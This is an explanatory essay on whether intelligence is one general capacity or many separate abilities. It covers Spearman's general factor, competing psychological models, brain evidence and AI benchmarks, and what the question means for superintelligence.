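# Is intelligence one general capacity or many separate abilities, and what does the answer mean for superintelligence?

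## What does it mean to call intelligence general?

Intelligence is roughly the ability to reason, solve problems and learn from experience. Researchers have not agreed on a much more precise definition. In 1986, the psychologists Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman surveyed two dozen experts and got two dozen different definitions (Gignac and Szodorai, *Defining intelligence*, 2024).

Psychologists have argued since the early twentieth century, mostly over human test scores, about whether intelligence is one capacity or many, and artificial intelligence (AI) has reopened the argument. On the single-capacity view, one underlying ability explains performance across most intellectual tasks, and a person or a machine can have more or less of it. On the many-abilities view, intelligence is a set of abilities that can vary separately, with no single quantity behind them. The answer matters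 for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Improving a single capacity could make a machine better than humans at almost everything at once, but if abilities are separate, gains in one need not bring gains in the others.

### Language models and benchmarks

Much of the current argument is about language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text by having it predict what comes next. When a prediction is off, a training algorithm slightly adjusts the connections, and over many examples the network picks up grammar, facts and ways of working through a problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100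 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then train the model further, rewarding answers that people like or answers that a computer can check, such as the solution to a maths problem. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. The finished network can handle both French and chemistry, although nobody programmed in the rules of either.

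Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One called MMLU consists of exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law, and leading models get over 90% of them right. However, a model may have seen the questions during training. A high score also does not guarantee good work on a real job, a mismatch that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". The report also describes the abilities of current models as "jagged", because they do very well on some hard tasks but fail at some basic ones.

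### Four meanings of "general"

People who call intelligence general may be making any of these claims:

- Breadth: one system can do many kinds of task.
- Correlation: people who are good at one test tend to be good at others.
- Common cause: one mechanism produces performance across many tasks.
- Learning: a system can learn tasks that nobody built it for.

A system can satisfy one of these claims and fail the rest, although the claims are easy to confuse. A pocket calculator uses the same arithmetic circuit for every answer, whether the numbers are tax bills or planetary orbits, so within arithmetic its abilities have a common cause. But it has almost no breadth, and it learns nothing. Calculators as a group could even show correlation without any of them being broader. If someone tested a thousand of them, some with dying batteries, the ones that did badly at addition would tend to do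 badly at division too.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was far more impressive but hardly broader. It could evaluate 200 million chess positions per second and cope with ones that nobody had ever seen, but it could not have learned to play draughts. It had 480 chess chips, each with circuitry specialised for jobs such as generating moves, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Deep Blue 2 Chess Chip*. People also did much of the learning. After Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996, its engineers improved the formula that scored positions and hired more grandmasters to advise them before the rematch, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*.

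People can do many kinds of things and learn new ones. They cook, argue and file tax returns, and they can take up chess at forty, though humans did not evolve to play it. People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and summarise it with a single statistical dimension, the general factor or *g*. They disagree about whether the pattern has a common cause.

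Language models clearly have breadth. A single network, with one set of connection strengths, produces everything a model writes, but that does not settle whether the same internal process handles both poetry and algebra, just as having one brain does not settle it for people. Whether models have a general ability to learn is even harder to determine. Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve *novel* goals. They concluded in 2024 that AI systems mostly showed achievement or expertise rather than intelligence, since developers often train them on the content of the tests used to measure them. Later evidence weakens that conclusion. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems each year. Models can also follow instructions for an unfamiliar task without further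 training, though this ability varies a lot from task to task.

Each of the four claims needs some care of its own.

Breadth comes in degrees. An influential scheme by Morris and colleagues has two levels, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected and proposed five. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises them, a system at level two masters a set of related tasks, such as board games, and a system at level five can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks. But the number of tasks a system can do depends on how one divides them up. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) gets around this by sorting problems by difficulty.

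In their example, two agents attempt 24 problems grouped into six tasks, and each solves 15. Agent B is more general by their definition, even though agent A scores something on every task and B scores nothing on two of them. This is because B covers the whole range of tasks up to a certain difficulty. It reliably solves the easy problems, and its success rate drops sharply on the hard ones. A's failures are scattered over every level of difficulty, and there is one kind of problem that it never solves.

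The measure starts from ψ(*h*), an agent's average success on problems of difficulty *h*. The agent's capability is the area under this curve, ∫ψ(*h*)d*h*. Its generality is 1/*S*, where *S* is the spread of its successes along the difficulty scale. For a given capability, the spread is smallest when the agent solves everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond it. An assistant that could do every sort of simple task, but nothing harder, would be highly general and not very capable. A savant would be highly capable but not very general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared a person with a computer program on letter-series puzzles and found the person more general but less capable. The measure's weakness is that somebody has to choose the difficulty scale. Long division is hard for people and easy for a calculator, so a scale that suits one kind of mind may make another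 look erratic.

Correlations describe groups, so if only one person were left alive on Earth, *g* would no longer be measurable, even though that person's abilities would be unchanged. Gignac and Szodorai take this point from the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who contrasted *g* with memory. Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered basic facts about memory by experimenting on himself, but nobody could discover *g* that way. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that even a population with a strong general factor can contain a few very specialised individuals.

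As a result, psychologists and AI researchers use "general intelligence" to mean different things. Psychologists usually mean the variation that test scores share. AI researchers usually use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a machine with wide abilities, or one that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Gignac and Szodorai propose matching the psychological definition by redefining AGI as the shared variation in the scores of many AI systems. They accept that AGI might then appear at every level of AI performance, much as researchers have reported general factors in dogs and orangutans. Their definition is consistent, but a group of weak programs would show "AGI" if their scores rose and fell together, and most people who ask about AGI want to know how much a machine can do.

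Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that a model can have broad abilities without a common cause behind them. They define a model's generality as its average score over a range of tasks, 𝔼[*f*(*t*)], where *f*(*t*) is its score on task *t* and each task counts according to its weight in the environment. The formula contains no hidden quantity. They then imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains for the average over all three sports and gets a good all-rounder. Another trains only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third assumes that a hidden "athletic intelligence" drives performance in every sport, but finds that no such quantity fits the sports' conflicting demands.

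The formula shows that one can measure breadth without believing in a common cause. The robot example establishes less, because Dhar and colleagues stipulate that the third engineer fails. They also say that the successful robot learns a representation that transfers across all three sports, which looks a good deal like a common cause. Whether broad systems actually have a common cause is an empirical question.

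Intelligence can be called general because of what a system could learn to do. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes this as the capacity to "acquire and deploy competencies across any domain of tasks", given enough time and information. A newborn baby may learn almost anything, although it can do almost nothing yet. Practice can also make a person exceptional at a single task. Gignac and Szodorai describe a student who, after about 600 hours of practice, could repeat back 106 digits, where a typical adult manages about seven. Such gains tend not to carry over to other tasks. Norris and colleagues found in 2019 that training people to remember digits did not help them remember letters. To judge from a test score whether a system would do well at something new, we therefore also need to know what the system has practised.

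### The single-capacity and many-abilities views

In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) call the single-capacity view *realism* and the many-abilities view *pluralism*, and treat the two as ends of a spectrum. They split each view into claims about what exists, what researchers can find out and measure, and what they can rank.

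| | Single-capacity view (realism) | In between | Many-abilities view (pluralism) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exists | One universal computational process, which all intelligent systems carry out more or less well | Diverse abilities with some common principles | Many different processes that share no common measure |
| What researchers can know and measure | Science can discover the process and test for it in any system | Separate scores for each domain, alongside an overall score | Each process makes sense only within its own setting, so each needs its own tests |
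| What researchers can rank | Any systems, by how closely they approximate the universal process | Systems at a given task ("more intelligent at task T") | Nothing across systems; "more intelligent" has no general meaning |

Realism in this sense is a strong doctrine because it claims both that intelligence is real and that it is one thing, and it applies these claims to every possible mind. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the two claims are separable. Someone could think that people have five or six distinct abilities, all of them real. And a psychologist who believes that one ability underlies human test scores need not believe that octopuses or language models have the same one.

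Pluralists and realists disagree most deeply about what exists, as the example of desert ants shows. These ants live on nearly featureless ground and find their way home by keeping track of how far they have walked and in which direction. This would work badly in a forest, where an animal would do better to steer by landmarks. Pluralists conclude that there is no single best way to navigate, because what works well depends on the animal and the place. Realists reply that ants and humans are both solving one abstract problem, finding a good path under uncertainty, and differ only in how they carry out the solution. Pluralists answer that "path planning" is a description that human observers apply to the ant's behaviour afterwards. Both sides accept the same facts about ants, so more facts about ants will not end the disagreement. Evidence is more useful for narrower questions, such as whether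 scores on different tasks rise together, or whether training on one task helps with another.

The same thing happens with AI, where larger language models have tended to do better on many benchmarks at once. According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realists see this as progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see it as a sign that developers have become good at optimising for the benchmarks they chose. Averaging scores across many domains requires deciding how much each task counts, but it doesn't require a common cause, so Oldenburg and colleagues seem too quick to treat a combined score as a mark of realist thinking. Dhar and colleagues, who are the same three researchers, define generality as such an average.

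The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) gives the best-known popular version of the many-abilities view. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, he writes, and a calculator is "a genius in math". He rejects the picture of intelligence as a ladder with animals on the lower rungs, humans above them and AI on its way to surpassing humans.

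### Positions in between

Most people don't have to accept either view completely. Someone might believe that a universal process exists and still test each domain separately, because nobody yet has a universal test that works. A person who believes in many incomparable kinds of intelligence might still break each one down into algorithms to study it. Psychologists also compromise in different ways. Some put a general factor at the top of a hierarchy, with broader and narrower abilities beneath it. Others keep the broad abilities but leave out the general factor, and some describe a network of skills that influence one another.

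In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) take a middle position. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many different goals in many different settings. In their view, it comes in degrees, but it is not a unified capacity, and no single number captures it. One formula might weigh a system's strengths and weaknesses and give a score of 3.56, while another, equally plausible, would give a very different score. They still think chess machines are narrower than people by almost any reasonable standard, so rough comparisons are possible without a precise scale. They also warn that when language models score above the human average on IQ tests, this does not show that the models have whatever wider abilities go with a high score in people.

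Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent machines would probably kill everyone. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* they use "intelligence" to refer to capabilities, whatever internal processes produce them. Humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the last thirty years and chimpanzees have won none, which they think is enough to show that the word refers to something real. Oldenburg and colleagues associate fear of superintelligence with realism, but Yudkowsky and Soares fear it and define intelligence without mentioning a universal process.

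If, as strict pluralism holds, researchers may judge a creature's way of thinking only against its own surroundings, then every species that has survived counts as intelligent, and the word "intelligence" stops distinguishing anything. Oldenburg and colleagues accept this and suggest that pluralists look at other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents, how efficiently it works in its environment, or how innovative it is compared with others. I doubt that this helps a strict pluralist much, since calling one system more innovative than another also compares systems and needs a common standard.

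It is easier to keep comparing minds but tie each comparison to a task. Kelly does this in practice when he says that squirrels beat humans at remembering acorns, which ranks two very different minds on one task. He also predicts that no single machine will outperform humans at everything they do, and people can check this without first defining intelligence.

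## Do human test scores reveal a single ability?

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolboys who were good at classics also tended to be good at telling musical notes apart. His paper, *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, introduced the idea behind the general factor.

Much of Spearman's data came from 33 boys at an English preparatory school. He took their examination ranks in classics, French, English and mathematics and adjusted them for age, since older boys ranked higher. He also played the boys 48 pairs of tones, some only one vibration per second apart, and had them write down which was higher. The school gave him a ranking for musical ability. Twenty-two of the boys took music lessons and could hear much finer differences than the other eleven, so he left those eleven out when calculating the main correlations for pitch.

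A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores agree. It runs from 1 (perfect agreement) through 0 (no relationship) to −1 (exact reversal). Spearman's correlations were:

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

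All fifteen are positive. Oddly, musical ability went along with classics more closely than with an ear for pitch.

The sizes of the correlations also follow a pattern. Suppose a single quantity lies behind all six subjects, and each subject depends on it to a degree that psychologists call its loading. The correlation between two subjects is then the product of their loadings, so certain products of correlations have to match. For classics, French, maths and pitch, 0.70 × 0.65 should equal 0.66 × 0.67, and the results are close, at 0.455 and 0.442. Other sets of four fit less well. French, English, maths and pitch give 0.30 and 0.36 for two products that should be equal. According to *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025), Spearman later relied heavily on such comparisons to test for a general factor.

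Measurement errors make correlations look weaker than they are, and Spearman devised a correction. To check it, he had a man and a woman shoot repeatedly at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The man's hits correlated with the woman's at 0.52. The man's rounds correlated with one another at 0.74, and the woman's at 0.36. Dividing 0.52 by √(0.74 × 0.36) gives about 1.00, which is correct because both had aimed at the same bands.

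Spearman used the same formula to estimate the correlation between what the school subjects had in common and what pitch and music had in common, and got 1.04. A real correlation cannot be higher than 1, so the estimate was too high, as can easily happen with so few boys. He averaged it with 0.96 from a second formula and reported exactly 1.00. He concluded that all branches of intellectual activity depend on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". People tend to forget the words in parentheses, which allow for several functions rather than one.

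Spearman's sample was tiny, but later researchers found positive correlations in hundreds of studies, many with large samples from armies and schools. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, call the positive manifold "perhaps the most replicated result in all of psychology", although they reject Spearman's explanation of it.

### Extracting a general factor

Researchers can use a table of correlations to summarize each person's test scores as one number. They first rescale the scores on each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. They then find the weighted sum of scores that varies most from person to person, which is called the first principal component. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights alone could increase the spread.

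Take four tests that all correlate with one another at 0.5. None of them is special, so each gets the same weight, 0.5. If we simply added up the four scores, the total would have a variance of 4 + 12 × 0.5 = 10. The 4 comes from the tests themselves, and each of the six pairs of tests counts twice, which makes twelve. Giving every test a weight of 0.5 multiplies the variance by 0.25 and brings it down to 2.5. The four tests have a total variance of 4, so the first principal component accounts for

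(1 + 3 × 0.5)/4 = 62.5%

of it. Three further components account for 12.5% each.

The 62.5% overstates how much of the variance a general ability could explain, because the first component includes some of what is peculiar to each test. Even four unrelated tests would give a first component with 25% of the variance. Factor analysis, a related method, attributes to the general factor only the variance that the tests share. Here each test would have a loading of √0.5, or about 0.71, so the factor would account for the square of that, or half the variance. In large and varied sets of real tests, *g* usually accounts for 40 or 50%, according to Kovacs and Conway.

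They also point out that when all the correlations in a table are positive, a general factor that correlates positively with every test is mathematically guaranteed. So finding *g* adds nothing to finding the positive manifold, and psychologists still have to explain why the correlations are positive.

### Four explanations for the same correlations

The simplest explanation is a common cause. In this explanation, each person has some amount of general ability, and each test score is 0.71 times that amount plus 0.71 times something specific to the test. Any two tests then correlate at 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5, as in the example.

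In its purest form, the single-capacity view holds that one underlying cause produces *g*, but nobody has found that cause. Spearman thought it was mental energy, Jensen suggested the speed of mental operations, and Hans Eysenck emphasised how efficiently nerves transmit signals. The condition of the brain's white matter, the long fibres that connect distant regions, is among the more promising candidates, but according to Kovacs and Conway it explains only about 10% of the variation in *g*.

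**Sampling.** In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that a general factor can appear without a general ability. In a simple example, the mind has 1,000 independent elements, so a person's strength in one is unrelated to their strength in another. Thomson called these elements bonds and never settled what they were. They might be pieces of knowledge, habits of thought or the effects of genes. Each test uses 500 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests will have about 250 in common, half of what each one uses, so their scores correlate at about 250/500 = 0.5. More generally, if two tests use proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the elements, the expected correlation is √(*p*₁*p*₂).

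The result is the same table of correlations and the same 62.5%. In *Measuring mental capacity*, Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013) found Thomson's and Spearman's models "statistically indistinguishable", although the two models imply very different things about how the brain works.

Tredoux replies that Thomson only divided *g* into small pieces, because a bond that can help with any test is already a piece of general ability. This is partly a dispute about words. The total strength of a person's 1,000 bonds would predict performance on every test, and could be called general ability. But two people could have the same total and be strong in completely different bonds, so a neuroscientist would not find one property in their brains that made them both clever.

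Tredoux's other objection is more serious. Hard problems have steps that depend on one another, and calling up more bonds does not put those steps in order. Sampling theory also fits some of the data poorly. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem to need many of the same elements, yet the two tests correlate only modestly.

**Mutualism.** Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because they help one another grow. A better short-term memory helps a child to learn better strategies, for instance, and better strategies make memory more efficient. Their equation comes from ecology, where it describes species that benefit each other:

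d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is a person's level in ability *i*, and *a*ᵢ is how fast it develops. The first term describes growth that starts quickly and levels off at *K*ᵢ, the person's own endowment for that ability. The second term adds up the help from the other abilities, and *M*ᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*.

With two abilities that help each other equally, by an amount *m*, growth stops when

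*x*₁ = *K*₁ + *mx*₂ and *x*₂ = *K*₂ + *mx*₁.

Solving these gives *x*₁ = (*K*₁ + *mK*₂)/(1 − *m*²), and the same for *x*₂ with the endowments swapped. Each adult ability therefore depends on both endowments. Suppose *m* is 0.27 and a child has an endowment of 6 for both vocabulary and reasoning. Both abilities end up at about 8.2. Another child has the same endowment for reasoning but 10 for vocabulary. Her vocabulary reaches 12.5, and her reasoning reaches 9.4 instead of 8.2.

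If the two endowments are independent and equally variable across many children, the adult abilities correlate at 2*m*/(1 + *m*²), which is 0.5 when *m* = 0.27. With four abilities, links of about 0.16 are enough to reproduce the whole table from the worked example.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. When the abilities had independent endowments and no links, the correlations between them were close to zero. Links of only 0.05 raised the correlations to about 0.5, and a single general factor then fitted the data well. The pattern looked almost the same when they removed the links and made the endowments correlate at 0.5, as a believer in *g* would expect. It also held when a few of the links were negative, meaning that some abilities hindered each other.

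If mutualism is right, the general factor should get stronger as children's abilities develop. Gignac tested this in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013), using the scores of 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The general factor got slightly stronger up to about age ten, but much or all of the increase seemed to come from age groups taking different numbers of tests. He concluded that the data failed to confirm mutualism, while noting important limitations. The result counts against the theory, though perhaps not heavily. In one of the simulations by van der Maas and colleagues, the general factor reached full strength very early, before average ability had risen much. If the same is true of real children, a study that starts at age two and a half could miss most of the change.

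**Process overlap.** Kovacs and Conway agree with Thomson that tests draw on overlapping processes, but they do not think the overlap is random. A vocabulary question needs verbal processes, and a puzzle about rotating shapes needs spatial ones. Both also need executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind, ignoring distractions and switching between rules. Since so many tests need executive processes, scores on very different tests correlate.

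The theory also has a rule for combining processes. Within one domain, such as spatial thinking, a strength can make up for a weakness. Between domains it cannot, because a person has to meet each demand separately. The chance of a correct answer is therefore a product:

*P*(correct) = *P*(executive) × *P*(verbal) × …

Suppose someone has a 90% chance of managing the verbal part of a question but only a 50% chance of managing the executive part. Their chance of answering correctly is 45%, and perfect verbal skills would raise it only to 50%. If they are equally good at spatial thinking, their chance on a spatial question with the same executive demand is also 45%. The executive processes act as a bottleneck that hides what people can do in each domain.

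Two otherwise puzzling findings fit this explanation well. The general factor accounts for more of the variation among people with low scores than among people with high scores, as expected if low scorers more often fail at the bottleneck. In reaction-time tests, people's slowest responses correlate with *g* almost twice as strongly as their fastest ones. Slow responses often come from lapses of attention, which are executive failures. A study of people in the top 1% of intelligence did not find this difference between slow and fast responses.

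Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while doing something else, also fits. In one test, people read sentences aloud while remembering the last word of each. Compared with scores on plain memory tests, scores on such tests depend less on whether the material is verbal or spatial and correlate more strongly with reasoning. But this doesn't show that working memory and *g* are the same. One meta-analysis put their correlation at 0.48, which means that working memory accounts for about a quarter of the variation in *g*.

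On this theory, *g* results from the correlations, just as an index of general health results from the condition of a person's heart, lungs and joints but doesn't cause it. Kovacs and Conway (2019) say that treating *g* as a cause produces "an illusion of explanation", and that an IQ score is an index of specific abilities.

Kovacs and Conway argue that executive control is not a single general ability. Several tests of executive control correlate only weakly with one another, and brain damage can impair some executive functions and spare others. This is a good reason to doubt a single capacity, but their theory still gives human thinking a shared core of several processes, so it does not describe a mind made of completely separate talents.

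The four explanations can also all be partly true at once. Van der Maas and colleagues accept that, in the same person, some processes may matter far more than others, abilities may help each other, and tests may overlap.

### From Thurstone to multiple intelligences

Even Spearman's data contained something besides a single general factor. When he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones, each pair had something in common that the other lacked. He put the part shared by both languages at 74% and the rest at 26%.

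Vocabulary scores correlate more closely with reading comprehension than with mental rotation. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone built his theory on such clusters, taking each to be a separate ability. In 1938 he proposed a set of independent "primary mental abilities", with no general factor. But the clusters turned out to correlate with one another, so a general factor reappeared one level above them.

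Raymond Cattell and John Horn distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on knowledge, from crystallised intelligence, the ability to use knowledge and skills one already has. A person might use fluid intelligence to work out the rule behind a series of shapes and crystallised intelligence to define "ambiguous". John Carroll's 1993 survey of over 460 sets of test data arranged abilities in three layers, with narrow abilities at the bottom, broad ones such as fluid and crystallised intelligence in the middle, and *g* at the top.

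The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory combines these ideas. Its broad abilities also include visual-spatial thinking, speed and retrieval from memory. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reports a "wide consensus" on the hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top. But a hierarchy describes correlations, and each of the four explanations can produce one. Van der Maas and colleagues produced one in a simulation with links of 0.08 between abilities in the same group and 0.02 between abilities in different groups. The simulated people had four broad abilities with a general factor above them, though nothing in the model corresponded to that factor.

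Fluid intelligence stands out in the hierarchy because it correlates with *g* at 0.93 or higher, and sometimes perfectly, in the studies that Kovacs and Conway review. But changes in test scores over time give a reason to doubt that the two are the same. On tests of fluid reasoning, people have gained as much as 15 IQ points per generation, which is the distance from an average score to the top sixth of the population. Scores for vocabulary and mental arithmetic, which draw on crystallised ability, rose by only two or three points in half a century.

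If a single ability had improved, vocabulary should have improved with it. Defenders of *g* can reply that the gains were in specific abilities and *g* didn't change. But then scores on the tests that correlate most strongly with *g* can rise by 15 points without any change in *g*, so those tests are poor guides to how *g* differs between generations.

Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, published in 1983, is the best-known version of the many-abilities view. Gardner proposed seven relatively independent intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic, interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, naturalistic intelligence (recognising plants, animals and other natural things). He started from evidence other than test correlations, such as brain injuries that destroy one ability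 and spare others, and prodigies and savants who are extraordinary in one field.

Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon tested Gardner's theory in *Beyond g* (2006). They gave 200 adults two tests for each of the eight intelligences. If the intelligences were independent, scores in one area should have been poor predictors of scores in another. But the linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests loaded substantially on one general factor. The musical, bodily and intrapersonal tests were less closely related to it. Gardner objected that tests of this sort depend on language and logic whatever they are supposed to measure.

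He may be right about some of them, but the objection doesn't show that linguistic, logical and spatial intelligence are independent. In over a century of other tests, people who score well on one tend to score well on the others. Spearman's data also weigh against a separate musical intelligence, since the boys' musical rank correlated with every school subject at 0.5 or more. The theory is more useful as a reminder that people differ in ways a single score misses. A brilliant dancer, for example, may have an average IQ.

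### What *g* predicts

Whatever causes it, *g* is useful for prediction. Ian Deary and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English children in *Intelligence and educational achievement* (2007). They extracted a general factor from reasoning tests that the children took at eleven and another from their national examination results at sixteen. The two factors correlated at 0.81.

The link with work is weaker. For years psychologists cited a correlation of 0.51 between general mental ability and job performance. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had overcorrected for employers being able to measure performance only among the people they hire, and they lowered the estimate to 0.31. A correlation of that size is still useful to an employer with hundreds of applicants, but it leaves most of the differences in performance unexplained. *The Rise and Fall of G in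 AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) also lists health among the outcomes that *g* predicts. Adding scores for specific abilities improves some of these predictions, so a single score leaves out some useful information.

Different sets of tests also rank people similarly on *g*. Krakauer reports that general factors from independently constructed batteries correlate above 0.95. This rules out the possibility that *g* merely reflects a test designer's choice of puzzles, because then a battery heavy on vocabulary would rank people differently from one heavy on shapes.

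But we can't determine what *g* is from either the predictions or the agreement between batteries. Batteries would also agree under Thomson's model, because a large and varied set of tests draws on nearly all of his 1,000 elements, and the peculiarities of individual tests mostly cancel out. In the mutualism model, too, a summary of many connected abilities would predict school performance. Similarly, an index of household wealth, education and occupation predicts health quite well, though no single property of a family causes all three. To find out whether people have one ability or several, researchers need to study the mechanisms that produce the scores.

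### Shared and separate machinery in the brain

The neuroscientist John Duncan has long argued that one set of brain regions, which he calls the multiple-demand network, helps with almost any difficult task. These regions lie in the frontal and parietal lobes, towards the front and the upper back of the brain. Evelina Fedorenko, Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher tested the idea in *Broad domain generality in focal regions of frontal and parietal cortex* (2013).

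Earlier studies had often averaged the scans of many people, which can make two neighbouring regions look like one because the layout of the brain varies from person to person. Fedorenko and colleagues instead compared tasks within each person. They used seven tasks, including arithmetic, remembering information for a short time and ignoring misleading information, each with an easier and a harder version. Across the tasks, the same small patches of the frontal and parietal lobes were more active during the harder version.

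A brain region can be active during a task without being necessary for it. Brain damage provides better evidence of necessity. In 2010, Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues reported on 80 patients with damage to limited parts of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Damage to multiple-demand regions predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, but damage elsewhere did not.

Duncan had also designed an experiment that suggests what these regions might do. People watched two streams of letters and digits side by side on a screen and read aloud the letters from one of them. Near the end of each trial, a plus or minus sign indicated which side to watch for the rest of the trial. Some people ignored the sign, even though they had understood the instruction and could repeat it afterwards. Duncan called this goal neglect. It was very rare among people with above-average fluid intelligence but almost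 universal among those with a fluid IQ below 85. Patients with frontal lobe damage behave similarly. When the experimenters pointed out the mistake after each trial, people who had neglected the goal could perform normally.

Kovacs and Conway report that in later versions, giving people more to watch made no difference, but giving them more complicated instructions made neglect worse, even when the task itself was no harder to carry out. So fluid intelligence tests seem to partly measure the ability to keep a set of rules in mind and act on them. Nearly every unfamiliar task requires this, whether it involves words, numbers or shapes.

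All this is good evidence for common machinery, but the machinery doesn't correspond closely to *g*. Scans link fluid reasoning to the frontal and parietal lobes quite consistently, whether people are solving matrix puzzles, letter series or verbal syllogisms. Crystallised intelligence is more closely related to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain. General factors from different test batteries are almost identical statistically, but their brain correlates differ depending on how many tests of each kind are in the battery. This is much easier to explain if *g* is an average over several properties of the brain than if it is a single property.

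Language is the clearest case of an ability with its own machinery in the brain, even though many philosophers have thought that we reason in words and a test-taker seems to need words for most of an IQ test. In *Language and thought are not the same thing* (2016), Fedorenko and the neuropsychologist Rosemary Varley reviewed evidence from people with global aphasia, who have lost almost all ability to produce or understand language, usually after a large stroke in the left half of the brain. Some of these people can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems, find their way around and work out what another person is thinking. In brain scans of healthy people, the regions that respond strongly to sentences respond little or not at all when the same person does arithmetic or a working-memory task.

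Varley and colleagues tested three such patients in *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005). All three men had extensive damage to the language areas and could not reliably use grammar to tell who did what to whom in a sentence. Yet they still understood structure in arithmetic, solving subtractions in which the order of the numbers mattered and handling calculations with brackets.

These patients show that an adult can reason without a working language system, but all three men had talked for decades before their injuries, so their cases do not show that anyone could have learned to reason without ever having language. Van der Maas and colleagues make a similar point about brain damage in general. Two abilities may correlate because one helped the other develop in childhood, even though each may work well alone by adulthood.

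Kovacs and Conway draw a stronger conclusion from injuries that impair verbal ability and spare spatial ability, or the reverse. If John used the same general ability for a vocabulary test and a mental rotation test, they argue, damage could not ruin his performance on only one of them. This counts against the view that a single ability explains performance on every test, which few people now hold. But both tests could still draw on a shared ability as well as separate ones, just as a lamp stays on when a kettle on the same electricity supply breaks. Ruling out a shared ability would require showing that no injury ever affects both kinds of test, and damage to the multiple-demand regions seems to impair many kinds of reasoning at once.

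The brain evidence therefore fits process overlap theory better than it fits either extreme. People have specialised systems, such as language, and a shared system for controlling how they use the specialised ones. Whether to call the shared system one ability or several depends on how finely researchers can divide it, and they have already divided it into several parts.

### What *g* leaves out

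Since *g* exists only in comparisons between people, it cannot reflect anything that everyone has to the same degree. Some reasoning puzzles, for instance, can't be solved without the colour vision to tell red shapes from yellow and green ones. But Kovacs and Conway point out that among people with normal sight, colour vision would have almost nothing to do with who gets a high score. If colour-blind people also took the test, colour vision could explain much of the difference in scores, even though solving the puzzles would require the same steps as before.

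Some AI researchers use pigeons to illustrate how a general factor can describe differences in an ability without explaining how the ability works. Suppose an inventor wanted to build the first aeroplane and began by measuring the speed, turning circle and endurance of several hundred pigeons. The measurements might well correlate, since a healthy pigeon does most things better than a sick one. The inventor could extract a general factor, call it Fly-Q and use it to predict which pigeons would win races. But Fly-Q would not help the inventor build an aeroplane, because it describes why some pigeons fly better than others, not how any pigeon stays in the air. The statistics would not show that wings matter, since every pigeon in the sample has them.

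*g* may help explain why one student finds chemistry easier than another, but it doesn't explain why humans can learn chemistry and other apes can't. A general factor in the scores of AI systems would have the same limitation. If everyone had the same general ability to learn, that ability would contribute nothing to the correlations between their test scores, and *g* would reflect only the smaller things that vary between people. If people instead had a hundred separate mental systems, their scores could still show a strong *g* because a common influence, such as childhood illness, had affected all hundred systems in some people and none in others.

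## Can any mind be general across all problems?

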